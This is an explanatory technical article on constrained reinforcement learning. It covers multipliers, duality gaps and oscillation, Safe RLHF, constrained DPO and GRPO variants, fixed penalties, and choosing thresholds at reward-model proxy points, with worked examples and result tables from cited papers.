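The mathematical model behind most reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function. A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions, and the task is to

maximize V₀(π), subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π under reward function i and cᵢ is that objective's threshold. The classic reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

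An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises. With constraints, there is often no such policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with a small example. An agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. It earns 1 on both reward functions in the right state. In the left state, it can stay and earn nothing, or move and earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. The second reward must average at least zero.

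Suppose the agent starts on the left two thirds of the time. If it always moves, the second reward averages −1/3, which breaks the constraint. If it never moves, the main reward averages 1/3. If it moves half the time, the second reward averages zero and the main reward averages 2/3, twice what it averages when the agent never moves. The best policy also depends on how often the agent starts on the left. If it starts there 80 per cent of the time, it should move only a quarter of the time.

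Some designers can't accept randomness because they must be able to explain or reproduce each decision. The blog post shows that ruling it out makes the problem computationally harder. Even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does this quickly in every case.

### The duality gap

The multiplier method works on what mathematicians call the dual problem. Suppose the robot needs an economy of 4, and consider the score

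speed + λ(economy − 4)

Any behaviour that meets the requirement scores at least its own speed, because the second term is not negative. The highest score at a given λ is therefore an upper limit on the speed the robot can reach while meeting the requirement. This limit is 10 at λ = 0, 8.5 at λ = 0.5 and 10 again at λ = 1. The lowest limit for any λ is 8.5, and the robot reaches that speed by using A and B equally often. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest limit and the highest speed that meets the requirement, so here it is zero. If the robot is not allowed to randomise, the fastest policy that meets the requirement is B, with a speed of 7, and the gap is 1.5.

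Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero when policies may randomise, rewards are bounded, and at least one policy meets every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). This was not obvious, because expected return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave maximisation problems often have a gap.

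The proof treats the best achievable main reward as a function of the thresholds. The gap is zero if this function is concave, meaning that its graph never lies below a straight line between two of its points. With randomisation, the robot's graph is concave, because it falls in a straight line from a speed of 10 at threshold 1 to 7 at threshold 7, and then more steeply to 1 at threshold 10. Without randomisation, the graph is a staircase, which is not concave.

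For the general case, Paternain and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. Expected returns are weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are an average of theirs, so its returns are the same average of their returns. This makes the graph concave. The robot can therefore get the same average results by randomising at each junction with suitable probabilities, rather than tossing a coin before setting out.

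Varying the weights therefore produces the same Pareto front as varying the thresholds. Paternain and colleagues think thresholds are often considerably easier to specify than weights. Lin, Liu and colleagues use the theorem in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but they regard both as hard to choose.

A neural network can't represent every possible policy, which leaves a small gap. The proven bound on this gap is proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, so γ = 0.99 multiplies the error by 100. The bound also grows with the multipliers, so the guarantee is weaker when meeting a requirement means giving up a lot of reward. Paternain and colleagues add that the networks people use often output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, so they can't closely approximate every policy.

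One test of the theory used a grid world with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. Computing the best path exactly for each multiplier made the gap vanish. When the policy took only one learning step per multiplier update, the gap closed more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. With a very coarse representation of the policy, the agent could not learn to reach the goal.

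The theorem doesn't cover most of M-PAC's violation measures, because its constraints apply to rewards for states and actions, and those measures also depend on the policy's own probabilities. Paternain and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover limits on how far one policy may diverge from another, though they wouldn't be surprised if someone could extend it.

### Why a multiplier can oscillate

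A zero gap means that the right multiplier exists, but training with it may not produce the right policy. At λ = 0.5, A and B both score 10.5, and so does every mixture of them. An algorithm that maximizes this score could therefore return any of these policies instead of the even split. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the correct multipliers are enough.

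Suppose the operator starts with λ = 0, retrains the robot fully after every update to λ, and uses a step size of 0.05. The robot learns A, which is 3 points short of the required economy, so λ rises by 0.15. It learns A again at 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. At 0.60 it learns B, which has 3 points to spare, so λ falls back to 0.45 and the robot returns to A. From then on it alternates between A and B. A smaller step size narrows the swings in λ, but the robot still switches completely from one policy to the other. If the requirement is 8, it eventually learns B twice for every time it learns C.

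The average over time is correct in both cases because the multiplier accumulates past shortfalls. In the first case, λ always equals 0.05 times the total shortfall so far. Since λ never exceeds 0.60, the total shortfall never exceeds 12 points, and the average shortfall over a thousand rounds is at most 0.012 points.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this switching can prevent the method from ever finding the best policy. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. The correct multipliers are both 1, but at those values every policy earns the same, so the multipliers don't determine which to choose. In the experiment, the agent switched between always leaving a region and always staying there. Neither policy met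 the requirements, though the average over time did.

Updating the policy gradually, as M-PAC does, doesn't remove the problem. The policy lags behind the multiplier, so the multiplier overshoots. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a gradual version, the multiplier crossed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The delay made the temporary violations larger.

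The same behaviour occurs in more realistic tasks. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, but the average over several runs looked stable. The alternation did not occur when the limit was very high or very low, because one of the two rewards then dominated throughout.

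Whether this matters depends on how the operator will use the robot. A company that only needs an average economy of 4 across its fleet can keep both policies and use each half the time. If every robot must finish its shift, the company needs B, and stopping training at an arbitrary moment may leave it with A. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual guarantees hold for a random choice among all the policies from training, but storing them takes a lot of memory and any one of them may badly violate a constraint. In practice people deploy the last policy, which the guarantees don't cover. (Several remedies exist, most of which dampen the swings.)

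A constraint can describe the policy an operator wants even when the usual way of training with it can't find that policy. For example, if the robot may not randomise, requiring an economy of 3 singles out policy D, but the basic method can't find D because it trains on a weighted sum at every step.

### The four preferences in M-PAC

Durugkar and colleagues tried four preferences. Three of them use the KL divergence, which also limits policy changes in MO-MPO.

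| Preference | How M-PAC measures violation | Threshold for Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy (keep behaviour random) | KL divergence from choosing all actions with equal probability | 1.5 |
| Conservative updates | KL divergence from an older copy of the policy, which slowly follows the current one | 0.03 |
| Imitation of a reference policy | KL divergence from a policy trained to copy demonstrations | 0.1 |
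| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | −log π(a given s) times the action's advantage under a learned imitation reward | 0.1 |

The first two of these need no human feedback, and the other two use demonstrations rather than comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. A designer could turn comparisons into a constraint by fitting a reward model to them and requiring a minimum predicted reward. But comparisons don't determine the reward model's zero point, so the designer would have to set it for the threshold to be meaningful, for instance by giving a known piece of behaviour a score of zero.

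The entropy preference shows how a constraint differs from a penalty. Many algorithms give a bonus for randomness, which keeps pushing the policy toward randomness even when it is already quite random. M-PAC's constraint has an effect only once the policy becomes too predictable. The threshold must be below the largest possible divergence from equal probabilities, though. In a game with four actions, that divergence can't exceed log 4, about 1.39, so a threshold of 1.5 would never have an effect. A multiplier that stays at zero can therefore mean that the threshold is too loose.

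GAIL, the second imitation signal from the pendulum task, fits the scheme less well. M-PAC's definition requires a violation to be zero or positive, but GAIL's violation measure is based on an advantage, which can be negative. A threshold of 0.1 on this measure is hard to interpret.

### What the experiments found

For the pendulum task, Durugkar and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations from a trained agent and averaged the results over ten runs. M-PAC learned faster than A2C, the standard algorithm it extends, when it used the demonstrations. It also learned faster with only the entropy preference, only conservative updates, or both.

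The multipliers for imitating the reference policy and for conservative updates levelled off after an early rise, as they should once a policy reaches its thresholds. The GAIL multiplier kept climbing. Durugkar and colleagues attribute this to the signal that GAIL continued to provide, but under the update rule a multiplier climbs only while the measured violation exceeds its threshold. The curves therefore support the paper's conclusion, that the policy respects its constraints, for the first two preferences but not for GAIL.

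The Atari experiments on seven games used only the entropy and conservative-update preferences. The table shows average scores. PPO, another standard algorithm, also limits how much the policy changes in each update.

| Game | A2C | PPO | M-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,686 | 2,097 | 2,495 |
| BeamRider | 3,032 | 1,590 | 3,157 |
| Breakout | 303 | 275 | 327 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
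| Seaquest | 1,714 | 1,205 | 908 |
| Space Invaders | 745 | 943 | 600 |
| Qbert | 5,879 | 14,293 | 3,769 |

M-PAC beat both baselines, PPO and A2C, on three games, was about level with them on Pong and lost to both on the other three. It beat PPO by 19 per cent on Ms. Pac-Man but scored only about a quarter as much as PPO on Qbert. Durugkar and colleagues call these results preliminary. They ran M-PAC with ten random seeds per game, but took the PPO scores from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which averaged three runs. Five of the seven A2C scores also match that paper's figures exactly. The table gives no measure of spread, so it isn't clear whether the small leads on BeamRider and Breakout are more than chance.

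These experiments involved no human feedback, so they mainly show that adjustable multipliers can replace two common training aids without a consistent gain or loss. A separate test on Ms. Pac-Man is more relevant to human wishes because it used six episodes played by one non-expert. Adding the two imitation preferences based on these episodes made M-PAC learn faster.

Durugkar and colleagues warn that the method may miss the best policy if the preferences exclude it, either because they contradict each other or because they are poor guides to good behaviour. An agent that must stay close to a mediocre player's style may never play much better than that player. The robot's preferences would contradict each other if they required both an economy of at least 8 and a speed of at least 6. The robot can meet either requirement alone, but with an economy of 8 its highest possible speed is 5, so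 both multipliers would grow without limit.

They also warn about thresholds that are too tight. If the robot needs an economy of 11, it eventually learns C, which has a speed of 1 and an economy of only 10. Because the requirement is still not met, the multiplier keeps rising, and speed's share of the total weight shrinks towards zero. Durugkar and colleagues occasionally saw multipliers dominate the loss in this way when they used human demonstrations on Atari games. Ramirez and colleagues regard a multiplier that never stops growing as a useful sign that a constraint may be impossible to meet. With a fixed weight of more than two thirds on economy, the robot would also learn C, but nothing in the training would show that it had missed the target.

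## How does training with adjustable multipliers work in language models?

A chatbot can avoid harm by refusing every request, but then it is useless. Developers who want a chatbot to be helpful within limits can treat harmlessness as a constraint with a learned multiplier. The delivery robot had meters for both of its objectives, whereas measures of helpfulness and harm have to come from people's judgements. The usual training algorithms for language models also rescale rewards, which can change the multiplier's effect.

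### Safe RLHF

Josef Dai and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this approach in *Safe RLHF* (2023). In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater who says which of two answers is better must somehow weigh a useful but risky answer against a safe but empty one. Safe RLHF collects two separate judgements, one on which answer is more helpful and one on which is more harmful. Training then has four parts:

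1. A reward model r learns from the helpfulness comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. A cost model c learns from the harmfulness comparisons in the same way. People also label each answer as safe or unsafe, and the fitting pushes safe answers towards costs below zero and unsafe answers towards costs above zero.
3. The algorithm PPO trains the language model to maximize r − λc, while a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.
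4. The usual update adjusts the multiplier λ to keep the average cost at or below a threshold d.

The safe and unsafe labels supply the zero point that comparisons alone leave open, so a threshold of zero means something.

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings for Beaver-v3, one of the Safe RLHF team's models. Its multiplier started at 1 with a step size of 0.04. Its threshold was −3, so the average answer had to be well inside the safe region.

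According to *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), separating the two judgements has worked in practice, but only experiments support the existing methods. A model trained with Safe RLHF did poorly in one later test. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) had people judge the model's answers to prompts that included attempts to trick it. The judges found 64 per cent of the answers safe, and 59 per cent both safe and helpful. The researchers were promoting a rival method and wrote or selected the prompts themselves, so these figures may understate how well Safe RLHF does elsewhere.

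### Training without a cost model

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Wei and colleagues do without the first two by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model directly to comparisons. DPO takes the formula that Gans used for the best policy under a KL penalty, here of strength β, and solves it for the reward. The gap between two answers' rewards is then β times the difference between how much training has raised their log-probabilities, so the language model can serve as its own reward model.

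A constraint complicates this, because the final model should be the best one for r − λc, and nobody has compared answers on r − λc. Wei and colleagues solve the problem in two stages. They first use ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons to train a model π_r. They then train the final model π on the harmfulness comparisons, using

P(y₁ more harmful than y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = (β/λ) × [log(π_r(y₁)/π(y₁)) − log(π_r(y₂)/π(y₂))]

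To match the labels, the final model must make harmful answers less likely than π_r made them, and a larger λ requires a larger reduction. If two answers differ in cost by 0.1 and β is 0.1 (its value in the experiments), the odds of the more harmful answer against the other fall by a factor of about 7 when λ = 2 and about 55 when λ = 4. Wei and colleagues prove that, for a given λ, this procedure has the same best solutions as fitting the two separate models and then maximizing r − λc.

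To adjust λ, the program estimates the current model's average cost from 1,024 stored examples with safety labels, giving more weight to answers that the current model is more likely to produce. The adaptive run started from a model already trained at λ = 2 and took only 20 further steps, in less than an hour.

Wei and colleagues repeated this run with different thresholds and scored the results with the Safe RLHF team's reward and cost models. Higher scores are better in both columns.

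| Threshold | Harmlessness (negated cost) | Helpfulness (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 12.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.20 | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| 1.24 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| 1.28 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 1.40 | 0.8 | 8.1 |

The threshold works as a control, since every increase made the model more helpful and less harmless. But it is sensitive, and raising it by about a tenth, from 1.16 to 1.28, removed three quarters of the harmlessness score. Training estimates cost from yes-or-no labels, on a different scale from the scoring model's, so a threshold of 1.20 produced an average cost of about −10 on the scoring model's scale. A designer would have to train a model and measure it to find out what a threshold of 1.20 permits. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between neighbouring thresholds may be due to chance.

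A second version of the method has a threshold that is easier to interpret. It limits the probability that a rater would find the model's answer more harmful than one from the original model, and this limit was 0.4 in the adaptive run. This version also doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula, but it has to estimate a probability for each answer. The experiments used 1,000 comparisons per answer for this, which would be expensive with human raters.

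### Does the final model settle?

The delivery robot could not learn an even split between policies A and B, because at the correct multiplier both policies and all their mixtures scored the same. The KL penalty in language-model training breaks this tie. Suppose the robot can choose only A or B, starts with equal probabilities and pays a KL penalty of strength β. Its best probability of choosing A is

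1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 6λ)/β))

At λ = 0.5 this probability is one half for any β, which is the split the operator wanted. With a weak penalty, though, the robot still reacts sharply to small changes in λ. If β is 0.1, the probability falls from 95 per cent at λ = 0.45 to 5 per cent at λ = 0.55.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, argue that even with the KL penalty, the usual updates may never settle, so the final model has no general guarantee. They illustrate this with a game in which one player changes x, which stands for the policy, to increase the product xy, and the other changes y, which stands for the multiplier, to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps with a step size of 0.1, they circle the solution and drift outwards, and after 500 steps they are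 about twelve times as far from it as when they started.

Their remedy, optimistic updating, adds a trial step to each round. The program computes a trial policy from the previous trial multiplier, and a trial multiplier from the previous trial policy. It then returns to the policy and multiplier from the start of the round and updates them using the new trial values. Each update therefore uses an estimate of the other's next value. In the game above, 500 such rounds bring the players to less than a tenth of their original distance.

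The game has no KL penalty. If we add a penalty of βx²/2 for the first player, ordinary updates converge too, provided that β is larger than the step size. The circling is therefore mainly a risk when the penalty is weak or the steps are large. For the optimistic method, Li and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the best one if training can set the probability of every answer freely. For a neural network, they prove only that the final policy is near the best one, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

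Li and colleagues also describe two older methods for avoiding the problem. The first calculates the right multipliers from the formula for the best policy, then trains once. It assumes a network can reach this best policy, which may be false. The second trains the model almost to completion for each new value of the multipliers, which takes a lot of computation.

Other papers seek different guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* allows for conversations that may continue indefinitely, and proves convergence for two algorithms that learn from comparisons without fitting a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and builds on it with constraints that should hold with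 high confidence. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets the strictest requirement. Some methods gather feedback by running slightly altered copies of the current model, and this paper requires every such copy, and every version of the model during training, to satisfy the constraints.

### Normalising before or after adding up

PPO uses an extra network to predict how well the model will do, so that it can tell whether an answer was better than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common way to train language models, replaces this network with a comparison. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each answer is

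(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

With a reward and a constraint, the program can either add up the weighted components and then normalise the total, or normalise each component and then add up the results. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that the choice matters. Suppose a model writes four answers, and the designer puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on avoiding rule violations.

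| Answer | Helpfulness | Breaks the rule? | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | Yes | −0.16 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Yes | −1.41 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | No | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | No | 0.16 | −0.6 |

When the program adds the components first, it discourages answer 1 and encourages answer 4, although helpfulness has four times the weight. This happens because helpfulness varies little within the group, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while rule-breaking has a standard deviation of 0.5. Girgis and colleagues prove that, in general, a component's effective weight is λₖσₖ/σ_S, where λₖ is its weight, σₖ is its standard deviation in the group and σ_S is the standard deviation of the total. In the example, σ_S is 0.128, so helpfulness has an effective weight of 0.62 and rule-breaking 0.78. Because σ_S depends on all the weights, raising one constraint's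 multiplier also changes the effective weights of the reward and every other constraint.

Whether this is a distortion depends on what the weights mean. If one rule violation is worth 0.25 points of helpfulness, answer 4 is better than answer 1, and adding first ranks them correctly. If we normalise first, the weights express shares of influence, whatever the units. Girgis and colleagues accept that normalising first doesn't preserve the original objective, so the theory of multipliers no longer applies exactly. It also makes the penalty depend on how common violations are. In a group of 16 answers, the normalised scores for breaking and keeping the rule differ by 2 if half the answers break it, and by 4.1 if only one does.

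*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reaches the same remedy by a different argument. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the first answer earns nothing, the second deserves more credit for earning both rewards than for earning one. When GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, it gives the same advantages in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so the advantage for earning both is twice as large as for earning one. It then normalises again over the whole batch of prompts, which stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

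Another example from Liu and colleagues is less convincing. Two of its three answers earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives them all zero advantage. They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but after normalisation the two lists of rewards are exact opposites. With equal weights they cancel, so GDPO's advantages are also zero.

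A simpler fix is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, uses this variant of GRPO. The change was meant to reduce a bias related to question difficulty, so it reveals little about how DeepSeek weighs one reward against another. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a task where a model calls software tools, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as with ordinary GRPO, but failed to learn the required format.

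GDPO did better than GRPO in all their tests. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised the accuracy of two small models by up to 6.3 and 2.3 per cent, and more of their answers stayed short. Later papers have adopted GDPO, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) for a search agent and *Decomposer* (2026) for a model that turns musical scores into programs.

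Normalising each reward separately doesn't make the weights fully reliable. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often optimises for the easy one whatever the weights are. They recommend giving the easy reward only if the hard one has reached a set level, for example rewarding a short answer only if it is correct. The designer then has to choose that level, which acts as a threshold.

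### Constrained GRPO in driving and mathematics

Girgis and colleagues combined separate normalisation with learned multipliers. Each of their constraints is a yes-or-no test, so its threshold is a rate, such as "at most 1 per cent of runs may violate this". The weights on the reward and the constraints always sum to one, so no multiplier can grow without limit. However, a constraint that the model cannot meet may take nearly all the weight and stop progress on the others.

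The first test of the method used a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged. Each kind of violation was allowed in 1 per cent of cases. When the program added before normalising, the agent almost never touched lava, even though the multipliers were small. Training was also less stable. When the program normalised before adding, violations rose towards the permitted rate and the agent reached the goal more reliably.

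The driving experiments used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. A model with 3 billion parameters planned a car's path. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities, and three constraints had to hold in 99 per cent of scenes: no collisions that were the car's fault, staying on the drivable area, and driving in the right direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the car breaks a hard rule.

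| Method | On drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Fixed weights, adding first | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Fixed weights, normalising first | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Multipliers, adding first | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Multipliers, normalising first | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
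| PPO with multipliers | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

(The drivable-area and progress columns are for real scenes.)

The fixed weights in this table are 0.8 for the drivable area and 0.05 for the main reward. When the reward components were added before normalising, the car still left the drivable area more often than before training, and made more progress. Girgis and colleagues attribute such results to differences in how much the components vary. Normalising the components before adding them made the decline smaller, but only the methods with multipliers improved on the starting model.

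This is good evidence for multipliers but weaker evidence for this version of GRPO, because PPO with multipliers did slightly better on the synthetic scenes. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a better set may exist. Even their best model stayed on the drivable area in 93 per cent of real test scenes, well short of the 99 per cent target.

The mathematics experiments used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The reward was for short answers, and the constraints required correct answers, the right format and whole numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average length in tokens (word fragments) in brackets.

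| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9 (297) | 77.0 (330) | 76.8 (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, adding first | 64.0 (247) | 75.1 (335) | 73.1 (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 71.2 (293) | 80.2 (350) | 88.7 (257) |
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4 (347) | 64.2 (753) | 89.1 (328) |

For the largest model, the gain over GDPO partly reflects a different trade-off, because the answers were twice as long. For the two smaller models, the lengths were similar and constrained GRPO was still more accurate. The researchers set the required rate of correct answers to suit each model, at 75, 90 and 95 per cent from smallest to largest. All three models met these targets on the training problems but missed them on the test problems by 4 to 10 percentage points.

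### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit and colleagues want to remove the multiplier altogether. They object that it needs continual adjustment, makes training unstable and guarantees safety only on average over the course of training. They replace it with a penalty that has a fixed weight and applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold:

maximize (average reward) − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

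This differs from an ordinary weighted sum because the model gains nothing by reducing its cost further once it is below the threshold. Take the robot that needs an economy of 4 and chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. If λ is above 0.5, the correct multiplier for this requirement, the best choice is p = 0.5, which is the mixture the operator wants. If λ is below 0.5, the best choice is to always pick A. The designer therefore only needs a multiplier that is certain to be larger than the correct one.

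Pandit and colleagues give a rule for choosing the weight. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the best policy's average cost within ε of the threshold, because the penalty for a larger violation would exceed any reward the policy could gain. But this can require a very large weight. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. In their experiments, they instead tried several values and chose a moderate one without calculating R_max, so the rule's guarantee doesn't apply to the models they trained.

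Too large a weight also causes problems. Suppose the robot learns in steps of size 0.01. With λ = 1, p hovers around 0.5 and the average speed is just under 8.5. With λ = 30, p climbs slowly to 0.51, the penalty pushes it back to 0, and the climb starts again, so the average speed is only about 7.8. Smaller steps would reduce these swings but slow the training. Pandit and colleagues saw a similar loss of usefulness in their language model. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many answers to trick prompts remained unsafe. At a fixed weight of 30, all answers were in the safe region, but many were much less helpful. They concede that the right weight depends on the task, so the designer is back to choosing a number by trial and error.

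The fixed penalty still depends on the average cost over many answers, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they don't enforce safety for each answer.

Their method also changes the cost model, training it only on labels of safe or unsafe, whereas Safe RLHF relies mainly on comparisons. They tested the two changes separately and together, with people judging the answers.

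| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Labels only | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Labels only | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model alone raised the share of safe answers by 11 percentage points, and the fixed penalty alone raised it by 6. Much of the improvement therefore comes from measuring harm more accurately, which would also help a method with multipliers. On 1,000 test examples from the Safe RLHF data, the older cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model, trained on the same data for this test, flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones.

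These false alarms are real, but Pandit and colleagues' argument about comparisons doesn't explain them. Five answers yield ten comparisons but only five labels, so they argue that a harmless answer could get a positive cost simply because raters ranked it below even safer ones. In a small calculation, they fix the cost of a very safe answer at −0.9 and find that the cost of a slightly less safe one rises to 0.1. However, the loss function they give for Safe RLHF counts both answers' labels again in every comparison. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the same calculation gives −0.45, which is still on the safe side.

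Pandit and colleagues control single answers by applying the penalty after training. The model writes ten answers to a prompt, and the program picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for that answer's own excess cost. On 80 prompts, an expert judged 73 of the chosen answers both safe and helpful, compared with 44 when the same procedure used Safe RLHF. If the penalty is large enough, the chosen answer is guaranteed to exceed the cost threshold by at most a small margin, provided that at least one of the ten is safe and the cost model has scored them correctly.

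## Where do the thresholds come from when nobody knows them?

The delivery robot's threshold was easy to set because the operator can check the battery to see how economical the robot must be to last a full shift. A threshold improves on a weight when someone can judge the quantity like this, but much less so when the quantity is the output of a reward model. A developer has no obvious way to tell whether a chatbot's helpfulness score should reach 2 or 4, so choosing the threshold is as much a guess as choosing a weight.

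Designers can sometimes avoid guessing a threshold by choosing a measure that people understand. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) recommends costs that equal 1 when a particular event happens and 0 otherwise. The expected cost then corresponds to how often the event happens, so the threshold becomes a rate, such as driving on the pavement at most 1 per cent of the time. In earlier work with other kinds of cost, researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what range of costs to expect. Girgis and colleagues later used rates in Constrained GRPO, but they still set the required rate of correct answers separately for each size of model.

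A strict prohibition doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint hard when its threshold equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, and soft when the threshold is higher. "Never hit a pedestrian" is a hard constraint, while "Don't use too much battery" is a soft one because somebody has to decide how much is too much. If nobody can, the threshold has to come from a score that people trust more than the reward model, from examples of acceptable behaviour, or from questions about what is acceptable.

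### Finding the point where a reward model stops helping

The proxy point is the predicted reward beyond which a policy's behaviour gets worse as its predicted reward keeps rising. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposed using it as the threshold, so that training raises each predicted reward to its proxy point and no further.

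They tested this with GPT-2, a small language model, which had to write the next line of a conversation from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two rewards. The first, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches the original line, allowing for synonyms. The second, the intent reward, is 1 if a classifier assigns the new line the same purpose as the original, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

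Human ratings would have cost too much, so Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six automatic metrics as the evaluation score, three for wording quality and three for text diversity. They chose these metrics because they get worse when the model trains too long on METEOR or intent, not because they match human judgement. The experiment can therefore show whether the method finds and uses proxy points, but not how often such points occur with human raters.

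The team found the proxy points one at a time by training the model on a single reward without a KL penalty, five times for each reward. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased, and the proxy point was the reward value at the peak.

Points found in this way can be wrong when the two rewards are used together. Suppose true quality depends on two reward models' scores, x and y, as follows:

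quality = 6x + 6y − 2x² − 2y² − 2xy

If training on x leaves y at zero, quality peaks at x = 1.5. If the scores are correlated and y rises half as fast as x, the peak moves to about 1.29. When training can control both scores, quality is highest at x = y = 1, where it is 6. A designer who set both thresholds to 1.5, the peak for each score when trained on alone, would get a quality of only 4.5.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pooled the measurements from all their runs and fitted a degree-ten polynomial surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two rewards. They ignored regions with little data and took the highest point of the rest. This joint proxy point differed from the two separate ones, and using it as the pair of thresholds gave better results. They attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards, but they did not vary that correlation, so the experiment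 doesn't show how much of the difference it explains.

### Four ways to stop there

Knowing the proxy points leaves open what the model should maximise on the way to them. Moskovitz and colleagues compared four answers.

| Method | What training aims for |
|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Both rewards as near as possible to their proxy points, with a fixed weight on each squared distance |
| μ-PPO | A model as close as possible to the original, with each reward at or above its proxy point |
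| All-PPO | The highest weighted sum of rewards, with each reward at or below its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | A model as close as possible to the original, with each reward exactly at its proxy point |

PPO-SAT and All-PPO still need fixed weights. In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the main reward is the negative KL divergence from the original model. Maximizing this reward alone would leave the model unchanged, so any improvement must come from the constraints.

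The multipliers in μ-PPO lie between 0 and 1. If a reward passes its proxy point, its multiplier falls, but training doesn't push the reward back down. The multipliers in ξ-PPO lie between −1 and 1, so training can lower a reward that is too high. The weight on staying close to the original model is 2 minus the sum of the two multipliers. For example, if the intent reward is too low and has a multiplier of 0.5, and the METEOR reward is too high and has a multiplier of −0.2, that weight is 1.7.

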